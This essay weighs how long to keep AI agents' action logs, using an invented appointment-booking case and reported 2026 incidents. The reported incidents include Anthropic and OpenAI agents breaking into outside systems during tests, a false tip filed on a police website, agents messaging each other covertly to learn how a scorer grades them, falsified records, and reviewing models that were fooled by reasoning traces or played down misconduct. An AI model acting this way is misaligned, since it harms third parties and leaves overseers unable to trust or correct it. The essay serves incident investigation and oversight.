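# How long to keep the action logs of AI agents

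## What an agent's log records and whom it can help or harm

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task by taking actions such as searching an inbox, editing files, filling in forms, and making bookings and payments. A task often takes dozens of steps that nobody watches as they happen. Whoever builds or runs the agent keeps its action log, a timestamped record of its inputs, tool calls and outputs. The full text of one run or conversation is called a transcript.

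People need these records when an agent has done damage and nobody saw how. The records also contain diagnoses, passwords, private letters and the names of people who never used the agent, and an entry can count against someone long after it has stopped being informative. So someone has to decide how long to keep each part of a log, who may open it, and when to close it. AI companies, courts and legislators are now making these decisions for agents. Airlines, police forces, lenders and telephone companies have made similar decisions for much longer about cockpit recordings, criminal records, credit files and call data.

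### The layers of one run

In an invented case, a health insurer offers its members an AI agent that handles medical appointments. The insurer is the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. The provider is the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. On 26 March a patient asks the agent to move her clinic appointment on 14 May to the following week. The agent searches her inbox and finds two confirmations for that day, one for her own check-up at 9:40 and one for her brother's biopsy follow-up at 11:20, which he had forwarded so that she could drive him. It takes the reference number from the wrong email and sends a cancellation to an outside booking service. A support worker at the insurer, who oversees many such runs at once, is prompted to confirm the cancellation of "the appointment on 14 May" and clicks yes. Another patient takes the slot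 within minutes. The brother finds out on the day of his appointment, at the clinic's front desk. The discovery lag is the time between an action and the first moment someone looks for its record, here seven weeks.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the possible causes of an incident into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. System factors are choices in training and design that stay the same from one use to the next. Contextual factors are specific to each use and include the user's wording of the task, the tools available and the information the agent encountered. Cognitive errors are failures in how the agent responded to these factors, and the term doesn't imply a human-like mind. The layers of the log differ in which of these causes they can reveal. The layers include the scaffolding, which is the ordinary code that assembles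 the model's input and passes its output to tools, and the reasoning trace, which is the text a model writes while working out what to do.

| Layer | In the invented run | Who is likely to hold a copy | Causes it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Standing instructions, such as an order to finish bookings without checking back with the member | Insurer, provider | System |
| User prompt | The request about 14 May | Patient, insurer, provider | Contextual |
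| Outside content | Both confirmations and whatever else the inbox search returned | Patient, insurer, provider | Contextual |
| Scaffolding logs | How the code trimmed the emails and built the booking request | Insurer | System |
| Reasoning trace | The text in which the model settled on a reference number | Provider, sometimes the insurer | All three |
| Tool calls, results and replies | The cancellation, the service's answer, the message to the patient | Insurer, provider; the booking service and the patient for their own part | All three |
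| Metadata | Times, session identifiers, model identifier | Each party for its own part | All three |

Different faults could have caused the same cancellation. The scaffolding might have cut every email down to its first few lines, so that the brother's name never reached the model. An investigator could find that fault by comparing the scaffolding log with the email, but not by reading the reasoning trace alone. Or a stranger might have used a third email to instruct any agent that read it to cancel bookings, in which case the fault would be in the outside content. If the model had both confirmations in full and still chose wrongly, the error is cognitive, and Ezell and colleagues divide such errors by function. The agent may have overlooked the name (observation), taken a forwarded message for the patient's own (understanding), chosen to cancel before it had secured a new slot (decision-making),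 or picked the right reference and sent the wrong one (action execution).

The reasoning trace is the least trustworthy layer of the log, though it is the natural place to look for the difference between those four. Ezell and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning does not always match what produced its action, and they cite research suggesting that penalising models for reasoning openly about cheating could lead them to hide it. The tool call is more reliable, because the booking service either received that reference number or did not.

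EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows what investigators lose without these layers. Copilot is an office assistant with access to its user's email. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make it leak confidential data without the user clicking on anything, and Microsoft fixed the flaw after they reported it. The public advisories describe what happened but, as Ezell and colleagues point out, omit the material that would explain why the assistant complied: the email as the system processed it, the intermediate prompts, the reasoning trace, and the record of changes to Copilot's defences. Without this material, an outsider cannot tell whether the assistant mistook the commands for the user's own or recognised that they came from elsewhere and followed them anyway, and cannot judge whether the fix addressed the underlying cause.

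A log with only times, identifiers and a success code would have shown no problem in the appointment case, since the cancellation went through. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of logging methods, treats such fields as insufficient without the content of inputs and results. It also lists permissions as a separate layer. That layer might be the decisive one for the brother, because it would record whether anybody had authorised the agent to change a booking in his name.

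No party holds the complete set of records, though the insurer comes closest. The provider may have the model's inputs and outputs, unless the insurer has signed a zero data retention contract, under which the provider does not store them by default. The booking service knows which request arrived but not why. Some details, such as the patient's account settings and the permissions she gave the agent, may exist only on her side. Copies can also end up with firms that none of these parties has heard of. *Tracking Conversations* (2026) tested 20 chatbot websites by typing "pregnancy test near me" and found that some of them sent the text of the conversation to an outside analytics service in readable form.

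### What people use a log for

The insurer's engineers want to find the cause so they can fix it. Lawyers want to know who is liable: the insurer that wrote the instructions, the provider whose model misread an email, or the booking service that accepted a cancellation from someone other than the patient. *Auditable Agents* (2026) groups these aims under auditability, the ability to reconstruct what an agent did, check whether it complied with policy, and attribute responsibility. An agent's compliance doesn't necessarily clear the insurer, because the agent may have cancelled the slot by following a bad policy exactly.

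The brother, by contrast, wants his appointment. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) lists four remedies drawn from the literature on public services: redress, which restores what the person should have had; sanctions on those responsible; monetary compensation; and a guarantee that the failure will not recur. These remedies require very different parts of the log. For redress, the brother needs one line showing that an agent sent the cancellation and he did not. For compensation, he needs the same line and evidence of how the delay harmed him, most of which is in medical files rather than the log. To prevent a repeat, engineers need the thick layers, which hold the emails, scaffolding and reasoning, though perhaps only until they understand the fault. The layers with the most private content may therefore be useful for the shortest time, at least when somebody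 notices the fault early.

A log can also clear people of blame. The support worker's click is recorded with her name and the time, and a manager looking for someone to blame could stop there. Only a record of what the box displayed, a date without a patient's name, shows that she could not have caught the error. The clinic's files also wrongly list the brother as having cancelled. Deleting the log would harm both of them by leaving a false record against each and no evidence to dispute it.

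A log does not guarantee a remedy for someone an agent has harmed. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) describe a log as evidence for an accountability procedure, not the procedure itself. They examined 63 public documents about agent systems, 46 of them research papers, and found monitoring traces clearly described in 37, a way to recover from a wrong action in 2, and a way for people to contest one in 1. The sample favours systems with detailed documentation and covers only public material, so companies may have better arrangements that they have not published. Their more useful point for retention is that different readers need different views of the same record. Developers need the detailed run, while an affected third party may need only the action that affected them, the authority behind it, the organisation responsible and a route to correction, all tied to the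 same identifier as the full log.

### Whom a log can hurt

The most obvious harm is exposure, which in the invented case affects both the patient and her brother. The patient chose to use the agent, but her brother, whose biopsy is in the log, did not and probably doesn't know the log exists. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a medical agent that must be auditable because it can make catastrophic errors, but whose audit trail may contain intimate facts about patients. A full log also attracts thieves because it can combine the task, the reasoning, retrieved personal data and details of access tokens. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls such a log "a high-value target".

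Most of the secrets in an agent's log may be in what the agent itself wrote. *Soei* (2026), which describes a prototype record-keeping system for software agents, searched 45 sessions from five months of one developer's work with agents. It found 1,326 records with strings that looked like credentials, spread over 16 of the sessions. Only 44 of these records were human prompts. The other 1,282, about 97 per cent, were the agents' own messages and the arguments they passed to tools, because agents repeat a secret once they have it. Most of the matches may be harmless look-alikes, since only 208 were high-confidence, and those came from five distinct tokens. The sessions also cover only one person's coding, so the results may not hold for other material, such as a hospital's correspondence. Still, redacting only what users typed would probably miss nearly all the secrets in a log. A condensed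 ledger of the same sessions, filtered before anything was stored, contained no matches.

Even if no one steals a log, the organisation that holds it can reuse it for another purpose. The insurer could consult the inbox search when it next sets a premium, the provider could train a model on the transcript, and a manager could rank support workers by how fast they click. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 people who manage, build or use algorithmic systems at work. Of these, 74 per cent said their organisation kept records to monitor or improve the system's performance and 51 per cent to verify appropriate use, so the same records already serve several purposes. Only 18 per cent agreed that reuse of the data was a concern. The researchers think this suggests that organisations have not thought hard about reuse. That seems a fair reading, though a respondent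 whose firm has good controls would give the same answer.

An agent's log also records the people who supervise it. In the same survey, 22 per cent said that employees changed their behaviour after record-keeping began, often for the better, with more careful documentation. But 23 of the 100 reported that employees had tried to resist or evade it. One described colleagues who altered information in bulk to meet their performance targets and changed it back after the audit. The percentages are rough, because respondents described their workplaces from memory on an online survey platform, but they matter less than the mechanism, which is that a log becomes less reliable when people fear it will be used to discipline them.

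A log can also harm the agent's maker. System prompts and scaffolding are commercial secrets, and a log may expose them. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a collection of failure records for testing how well people and programs can trace a fault to its source, notes that the step-by-step inputs and outputs essential for that work may reveal proprietary logic. The log can also be used as evidence against the company that keeps it. Ezell and colleagues observe that uncertainty about liability can discourage firms from documenting incidents fully. Incomplete documentation harms the public as well as the firm, which is a reason to be careful about giving litigants open access to every log.

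Another harm is stigma, the lasting disadvantage that a visible record brings to the person, firm or agent it describes. The clinic's booking screen may flag the brother as someone who cancels. An error may stay on the support worker's file. People may still associate the product with a headline about the agent that cancelled a biopsy follow-up long after the insurer has replaced the model, the prompt and the code. Exposure can do its damage in an afternoon, but stigma builds over time as the entry becomes less informative about what it describes and stays just as easy to find.

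### Do people hold back when they know of a record?

A log that makes patients less frank with an assistant does harm even if nobody opens it. Courts and scholars have long doubted that anyone could measure this effect, since it consists of things people did not say or look up.

The strongest behavioural evidence comes from Wikipedia traffic rather than from AI agents. In June 2013 the press reported, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the US National Security Agency was monitoring internet use on a large scale. In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) used the news as a natural experiment. He counted monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles from January 2012 to August 2014 and fitted separate trends before and after the revelations (an interrupted time series). The articles matched terrorism keywords on a government monitoring list, such as "dirty bomb", and a panel of 415 internet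 users rated how sensitive each topic was. For the 30 articles in the final analysis, drawn from the more sensitive topics, views dropped at once by about 26 per cent. Wikipedia traffic as a whole fell by 15 per cent in the same month, so the news could explain about 11 percentage points of the drop. Comparison groups of articles on infrastructure, domestic security agencies and popular subjects showed no statistically significant drop.

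The effect is probably real and smaller than the headline figure. Readership of the articles on security agencies also fell, by 19 per cent in one version of the analysis and by 7 per cent after a statistical correction. A drop that is not statistically significant in 32 monthly data points may still be real. Penney's long-term decline appears only after he leaves out the article on Hamas, whose readership soared during two conflicts in Gaza. He also cites a study by Marthews and Tucker, who found that Google searches for sensitive terms fell by 5 per cent over the same events.

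Evidence from chatbots is closer to the subject but weaker. In *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel, 2025), 127 Americans talked to a chatbot in two sessions a day apart. Half talked to a "companion" that said it would remember them, and half to a "stranger" that said it would forget. When asked about loneliness and loss, people rated their comfort at 5.98 out of 7 with the stranger and 5.53 with the companion. The difference appeared only among those who got these emotional questions in the first session, not among those who started with books and cooking. Neither self-reported honesty nor the length of answers differed significantly. People felt somewhat more comfortable with the stranger, but the study does not show that they disclosed more to it.

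*I, Robot?* (2025) includes a diary by someone who collected their own speech over seven months to personalise an AI communication aid. Within the first two weeks, they noticed that they were increasingly censoring themselves. This is the experience of only one person, who knew exactly what the log was for.

None of this research compared a short retention period with a long one. Participants reacted to who might be reading, or to whether the other party would remember at all, so the findings give no reason to prefer thirty days to two years. They do suggest that candour depends on what people believe about a record, and those beliefs can be wrong. Cox and colleagues logged every message in both groups, including those to the chatbot that said it would forget, although they did not read the contents.

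### Keeping a record and reading it

How long a record is kept and who may read it are separate choices, though arguments about retention often confuse them. The retention period is the time before erasure, and a law may set a minimum, a maximum or both. Erasure destroys the record and is complete only when every copy is gone. In the appointment case, that includes at least the copies held by the insurer, the provider and the booking service. Sealing keeps the record but closes it to most readers. Expungement, a criminal-law term for clearing a record, amounts to sealing in many US states and destruction in some. De-identification removes names and other details that point to a person, which makes recognition less likely but still possible. The clinic's receptionist would soon recognize the patient from a record of a biopsy follow-up at 11:20 on 14 May, forwarded to a sister.

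A shorter retention period is not obviously more private. The insurer could keep the transcript for thirty days and let every support worker browse it, or keep it for two years and open it only to an investigator with a stated reason. Sealing the transcript in this second way prevents most of the stigma, because stigma depends on who reads it. Theft and reuse by the insurer remain possible while the record exists, so sealing helps against them only to the extent that the lock is secure and the insurer acts in good faith. A few competent people need access to the record to find a cause, but it can be closed to everyone else. The insurer can also unseal it if the brother complains, though this is a drawback for anyone who worries that the insurer will find a pretext to look.

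A legal hold is a duty to suspend deletion of records that may matter to a lawsuit or an investigation, and it overrides the ordinary deletion schedule. But it can preserve only records that still exist. If the insurer and its partners erase everything after thirty days, and the brother learns of the cancellation on the forty-ninth, the records will have been gone for at least nineteen days by the time his lawyer asks the companies to keep them.

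## Anthropic's stored transcripts and incidents found months later

Some incidents discovered in 2026 had gone unnoticed for much longer than seven weeks. That summer Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, learned that its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during tests, in one case at least six months earlier. None of those organisations had complained. Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing transcripts that it had stored but mostly not read.

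### Searching the archive

The tests were cybersecurity evaluations, which measure a model's hacking ability by having it try to break into a practice network. Anthropic believed that these networks had no internet connection. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic began checking its own records on 23 July. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and by 24 July had found three incidents, each at a different organisation. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic sent out notices on 27 July.

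The two organisations Anthropic managed to contact had not detected anything. In the appointment case, the brother's complaint at least starts a search for records, but in these incidents there might never have been a complaint. In the most serious one, the model took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. Without the transcripts, that company might never have known that it needed to change its passwords.

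Anthropic found a fourth incident in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and was preparing to investigate. The transcripts included a set that the July search had missed. Anthropic scanned it and found that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third parties' systems in January. Anthropic's September report on the incidents describes the July search as "agentic", which generally means that AI agents choose where to look instead of a fixed program opening every file. The company chose this method because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly. The mistake seems to have been in choosing which transcripts to examine, rather than in reading them. Sorting the runs by their official settings would not have helped, because the prompt in all four incidents wrongly stated that the model had no internet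 access.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. They included everything from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, as well as training environments, the logs of subagents (agents that another agent starts to do part of a task), and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. Anthropic first scanned for signs of internet access, such as web addresses and public IP addresses, which left 9.2 million transcripts, a little under 2 per cent. Claude then reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

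It is reassuring that the search found the known cases, but four cases are a small test of a search that size. A model reviewing transcripts can also be misled by what it reads. Anthropic tested new monitors that rely on the reasoning trace, and they would have missed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5 because they accepted the argument in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated.

The first stage might have needed only a network log listing the addresses that each run contacted, and Anthropic concedes that it and its evaluation partner could have reviewed such logs more thoroughly. The second stage, working out why the models behaved as they did, required the full transcripts and took longer. In July the company wrote that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise, as their reasoning traces suggested. In September it wrote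 that it should not have made such strong claims based on those traces.

Anthropic revised its July explanation partly because of a method called resampling. Researchers restarted a model from a chosen point in the stored transcript, edited the evidence it saw, and checked whether it acted differently. Stronger hints that the systems were real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Resampling requires the full text up to the chosen point and a working copy of the same model. If Anthropic had erased everything but a summary of each incident in August, it would have been left with the July explanation.

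### Eleven months of unlogged flags

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, covers platforms on which contractors talk to the company's models and rate the answers. The models normally run with classifiers, filters meant to block help with biological weapons, but these did not run on any contractor traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, roughly 50,000 people had this unfiltered access and generated about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted them, many without screening that could stop even the less capable would-be attackers Anthropic plans for.

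The logging failure matters more for retention than the missing filters do. A flag meant only for internal use had switched off the blocking and also the logging of flagged traffic, so afterwards there was no list of suspicious exchanges to consult, only the raw transcripts.

Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 review every human message from the period. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams working on the same infrastructure, and 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately try to provoke harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen exercise transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but a handful of conversations had both legitimate and potentially dangerous uses.

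The review may not have been thorough, because people read only 92 of the 1,197 transcripts and everything else in it relied on one model to flag what looked harmful. But without raw transcripts, a company could not have said anything about what 50,000 people had done with unfiltered models. Anthropic also used the findings to correct an earlier safety claim. In February it rated the risk from its models as very low, but it had not considered the contractor platforms. It now rates the risk at that time as low rather than very low.

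The case also weakens the argument for keeping flagged records for a long time and erasing the rest early. That compromise would protect privacy, since most of the private material is in the unflagged records, but it depends on the flagging working. Here the same switch disabled both the filter and the record of what the filter should have caught. A pre-filtered ledger like the one in *Soei* would have the same weakness if its filter failed unnoticed.

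### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was doing an exercise in which it made up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carried them out. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a police site that collects tips from the public. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model filled in the form and indicated it might have information about an unsolved murder.

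Anthropic took more than two months to discover the false tip, according to a TechCrunch report relayed in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026). It notified the police on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026), 81 days after the tip was submitted. The police, who had not known about the tip, then found it in the site's records. The site had marked it as spam and never forwarded it to them.

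Two days later Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which lists four kinds of unintended action: submitting sensitive forms on real websites, running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, getting round a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool. Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations, partly at their request, and judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact.

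That seems right for a tip that landed in a spam folder, but the outcome depended on luck as well as records. If the site had emptied its spam every month, the police would have had only Anthropic's account of what happened. If the model had named a suspect and the tip had reached a detective, that person would have needed proof that the model made up the tip during an exercise, and Anthropic's transcript might have been the only proof.

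### How long each record had to last

The table shows how long each incident took to discover and what would have happened under three retention periods. One of these, six months, is also the legal minimum for some logs in the EU. The last three columns assume that people would have looked when they actually did, and that deletion would have removed every copy.

| Case | When it happened | When someone looked | Discovery lag | 30 days | Six months | One year |
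|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access by an early Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August 2026 | Six to eight months | Lost | Almost certainly lost | Survives |
| Three incidents found in July | April 2026 at the earliest | 23 July 2026 | About 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest | Earliest lost; others depend on their dates | Survive | Survive |
| Contractor exchanges | May 2025 to April 2026 | April 2026 or later | Eleven months or more for the oldest | At least ten months of exchanges lost | About half lost, or more | All survive an April review; a July review loses up to ten weeks |
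| False tip in Philadelphia | 18 July 2026 | Over two months later; police told on 7 October | Between two months and 81 days | Lost | Survives | Survives |

Keeping transcripts for thirty days would have been useless in nearly every case. The January incident shows most clearly why it matters whether they are kept for six months or a year. If Anthropic had kept them for only six months, the set it came across in August would almost certainly have contained nothing from January, and nobody would have told the victims.

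A one-year retention period barely covers the contractor exchanges. The flaw lasted eleven months before anyone fixed it, so the oldest records were already close to the limit when a review became possible. A continuous fault is harder to cover than a single bad action, because reviewers have to go back to the day the fault began.

### Why the lags are weak evidence for a number

The table alone is not enough to set a retention period, because it covers only about three separate lapses, all at one company. The four security incidents all occurred in evaluations built by the same outside partner, Irregular, so they count as roughly one lapse. The contractor platforms and the police form are the other two.

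Counting an incident also requires that its transcript still exist. If a company erases its transcripts after six months, every incident it finds in them will have a lag of less than six months, and its statistics will seem to confirm that six months is enough. Statisticians call this effect truncation. Anthropic's July report gives the number of runs reviewed but not the period they cover, so a reader can't tell how old an incident could be and still be found. The true lags may therefore be longer than those in the table.

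The selection is also biased in the opposite direction, toward incidents that people found late. When a monitor stops a bad action the same afternoon, there is no late discovery to include, and such cases may be far more common. The table shows that lags of many months occur, but not how often.

The timing also depended on chance. Anthropic started looking in July because OpenAI had made a disclosure two days earlier. If OpenAI had made it in November, the April transcripts would have been about seven months old, and Anthropic would have deleted them too under a six-month rule. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, observed that nothing in the company's account suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, was similarly unimpressed by the company's confidence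 in its automated monitoring, because it had not detected these incidents.

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that Anthropic had watched some high-risk evaluations in real time but had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The four incidents involved seven runs. If the company had randomly sampled one run in a hundred (an invented figure), its chance of picking at least one of the seven would have been about 7 per cent. At one in ten, the chance would have been roughly even.

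One objection is that long retention merely makes up for not reviewing transcripts promptly. A company that reviewed every transcript within a week would seldom need months-old ones, and a short retention period might push it to review them sooner. Anthropic has since begun blocking suspicious actions in its evaluations as they occur and has extended its automated monitoring to most internal use of agents. It reports that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in the incidents. If other companies do the same, they should find incidents earlier, and a retention period based on the events of 2026 could prove longer than necessary.

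The objection is partly right, but it assumes that the monitoring works. On the contractor platforms, the monitoring had failed and left no trace of its failure. The January incident was missed by a search for exactly that kind of event. An archive is most useful when the checks on it have failed and nobody has noticed yet, and Anthropic concluded from the contractor case that it was more likely to have similar problems it didn't know about. The case for keeping transcripts of internal tests for at least a year therefore seems good, mainly because there is so little reason not to.

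### Why customers' records are different

There is little reason not to keep test transcripts, because they contain few private facts. Anthropic ran the cybersecurity evaluations on separate infrastructure with no access to customer data, and the people in the scenarios were mostly fictional. The main exception is an incident in which a model downloaded a real company's user data in bulk, so the transcripts most worth keeping may also contain strangers' details. The contractors were also real people, and most of them could hold open-ended conversations rather than just score answers.

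The two-stage search would be hard to apply to customers' transcripts, which are full of private facts. It was efficient because the evaluations were supposed to have no internet connection, so a web address in the output could be a sign that something had gone wrong. Filtering for web addresses let Anthropic set aside 98 per cent of the archive without examining what the transcripts were about. But an agent that books appointments is supposed to contact outside websites, so the same filter would flag nearly all of its runs, and the company would have to search their content instead.

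AI companies already search customers' records for some purposes. In a threat intelligence report, Anthropic (2026) describes identifying and disrupting hacking operations in which customers, including suspected state-sponsored groups, used Claude, and few people would want it to stop doing this. Anthropic also used a tool designed to preserve privacy to analyse about 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025, for a study of how its assistant might weaken people's judgement. It found that roughly 1 conversation in 1,300 had the potential to severely distort someone's view of reality. But Anthropic also assessed whether users appeared vulnerable, for instance because they were in an acute crisis, which is sensitive information to infer about somebody even if the published result is only a rate.

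Restricting access can reduce the harm. In a pilot that let outside researchers study how people use Claude, Anthropic kept the raw conversations and ran all the computation on its own servers, and the researchers never saw the conversations. In the contractor review, machine search meant that staff opened only 92 transcripts from an archive of 133 million exchanges. By contrast, *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Joseph Cox, 2026) reports from leaked documents that people have been reading ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that some prompts contain sensitive personal information.

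Searching transcripts with a model still raises privacy concerns, even if fewer people read them. A model examined every message the contractors sent, and none of the marked transcripts that staff opened showed clearly concerning misuse. With customers, a false alarm like this would mean that a stranger reads a private conversation for nothing. Customers who know that a company can search a year of their conversations in an afternoon may also hold back, as Penney's Wikipedia readers seem to have done. The size of an archive used to give the people in it some protection because nobody had time to read it all, but models have largely removed that protection.

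Yet an agent working for a customer can do the same kind of damage as one in a test, and its victim may take just as long to find out. To find the false tip in the Philadelphia case, Anthropic would have needed only a record that a Claude model had submitted a form to a police website on 18 July. For a customer's agent, a company could keep a list of such outside actions for a year without keeping the conversations that led to them.

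## The outside investigation of OpenAI's agents and the reliability of logs

A list of an agent's outside actions helps a victim only if someone outside the company can read it and has reason to believe it. An investigation at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 had problems with both access and trust. In July, during a hacking test, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that the company had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in breaking into Hugging Face. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how an automated scorer would grade them.

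### Six days on OpenAI's premises

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report what they could learn in six days at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt, who works for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, joined under contract to METR. They originally planned to spend two days there at the end of July. After they asked how OpenAI assembled the data and pointed out where the data seemed incomplete, OpenAI invited them back twice in August. METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it values at about $400,000.

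The extra visits improved the evidence a good deal. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. For the third, it used a simpler search for any agent that had touched the main message board, and supplied 1,196 transcripts, including some from the earlier set. The researchers tested this larger collection by picking 100 of the board's messages at random and looking in the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They estimate that the collection includes the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the board's traffic, and a little over 90 per cent of what agents did there. They could run this test only because they had two overlapping records, the transcripts and the board.

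OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July. It chose these dates because an agent first gained administrator access to Artifactory, the internal software store where agents later left their messages, on 26 June, and the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. The researchers saw almost nothing from before 7 July, which may be why Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July. The investigation did not cover the agents' use of unauthorised message boards in training since May, or their compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

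Part of the early gap arose on 6 July, when OpenAI, while dealing with the security problem in Artifactory, switched to a fresh copy of the software, which erased every message that agents had left in the old one. The researchers received only one transcript from before that date, along with OpenAI's assurance that they were missing no critical steps. The switch need not have been an attempt to hide anything, since security teams are supposed to close holes quickly. But a rule that logs must be kept for a year doesn't protect them if a repair can wipe them after ten days. A company could prevent this by copying the affected system before cleaning it up.

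The surviving material was more than three people could read. The board's 1.2 million entries came to over 70,000 messages and files, and many of the roughly 1,300 transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. The researchers therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading, and they examined by hand a small number of passages it picked out. The model's reports filled more than a thousand pages. The researchers took some time to notice that one of these analysis agents had left out a large amount of data when it drew a chart, and that another had invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

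The model also understated the agents' misconduct. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit a misleadingly labelled change to a private Hugging Face project, but the analysis agent did not make clear that this was malicious. When the researchers asked a second analysis agent to check, it replied that the first might have exaggerated, because the other agents on the board had approved the plan. The same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, ran about 5 per cent of the attacking agents. Wijk and colleagues found no case in which it lied to them, but they are not confident that they would have noticed.

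The transcripts gave rough start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions, so the researchers had to reconstruct them. They checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Most transcripts were missing a small part of the run. The agents had also falsified records in at least 7 per cent of the transcripts, though every case the researchers found was a small test.

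The outside investigators also had no access to the model that drove about 95 per cent of the attackers. OpenAI had deactivated it, encrypted it and closed it to its own researchers. The investigators therefore could not do the kind of resampling that led Anthropic to revise its July explanation. Somebody might still run the model again, since OpenAI encrypted it rather than deleting it.

### The dispute over access

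OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the public report, though the researchers were free to describe the scope and terms of their work in general. It allowed thirty verbatim passages of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in the private version, and cut some background on how the main model was trained and used. At the start of the report, the researchers state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted. This is a useful safeguard because readers at least learn whether the researchers objected.

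Some readers criticized the investigation. The researchers also posted their findings on the web forum LessWrong, where one commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* argued that the report was not independent because OpenAI could edit it and could refuse access next time if it disliked the result. Another complained that the team was too small and the questions too narrow. A third thought the researchers should have asked for the logs from before 7 July, when the agents began to cooperate, and withdrawn publicly if OpenAI refused. In *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, an article in the AI policy publication *Transformer*, Jackson and Ford (2026) found the limits of the investigation more frightening than the incident.

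In a letter to OpenAI dated 9 September, US senator Blumenthal (2026) asked whether the company had denied the investigators anything they requested and whether they had seen the prompt logs for the whole operation. He asked because other researchers had since found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, apparently from OpenAI's agents, which had used the site to communicate for weeks. If so, some important evidence was on a public page, outside both OpenAI's logs and the period the company had chosen.

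The investigators, Wijk and colleagues, reply that OpenAI shared the material voluntarily, answered their questions openly and gave them more data when they asked. They didn't want to discourage other companies from doing the same, and they admit that this concern influenced some of their decisions in drafting and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions. The admission is to their credit, but it also supports the critics' main point that an investigator has a reason to be lenient with a company whose goodwill they need for the next case.

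The investigation established how many agents took part, how they organised themselves and what reasons they wrote down, none of which flatters OpenAI. The critics therefore go too far if they mean that it could find out nothing. But its terms did prevent it from explaining the behaviour. The seven agreed questions left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work.

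According to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, Arnold and Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI argue that the problem is legal, because no US government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate such an incident. Outsiders therefore depend on the company's consent. Arnold and Llerena want a federal body, modelled on the one that investigates air accidents, with the power to compel documents and testimony. It would open a case only when an incident met set conditions, and the law would protect some confidential material. Their model also includes a duty to preserve records, which is the important part for retention.

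### What METR asked for and what Anthropic agreed to

METR had described a fuller kind of investigation before its staff went to OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to track incidents of agent misbehaviour systematically and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. Investigators would establish what the agents did and how their reasoning developed, then look for the root cause. They would ask whether particular training runs rewarded the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the proposed remedy would deal with the source.

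To answer such questions, researchers would run the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. They would also use classifiers to search the training data for earlier cases. For the most thorough work, METR suggests ablation, which means removing part of the training data and seeing how the resulting model behaves. It concedes all this could take weeks or months and that a narrower first inquiry could give the public the basic facts sooner.

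In September Anthropic announced an agreement with METR to investigate its own four incidents, on wider terms than OpenAI's.

| | OpenAI's investigation | Anthropic's agreement | METR's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
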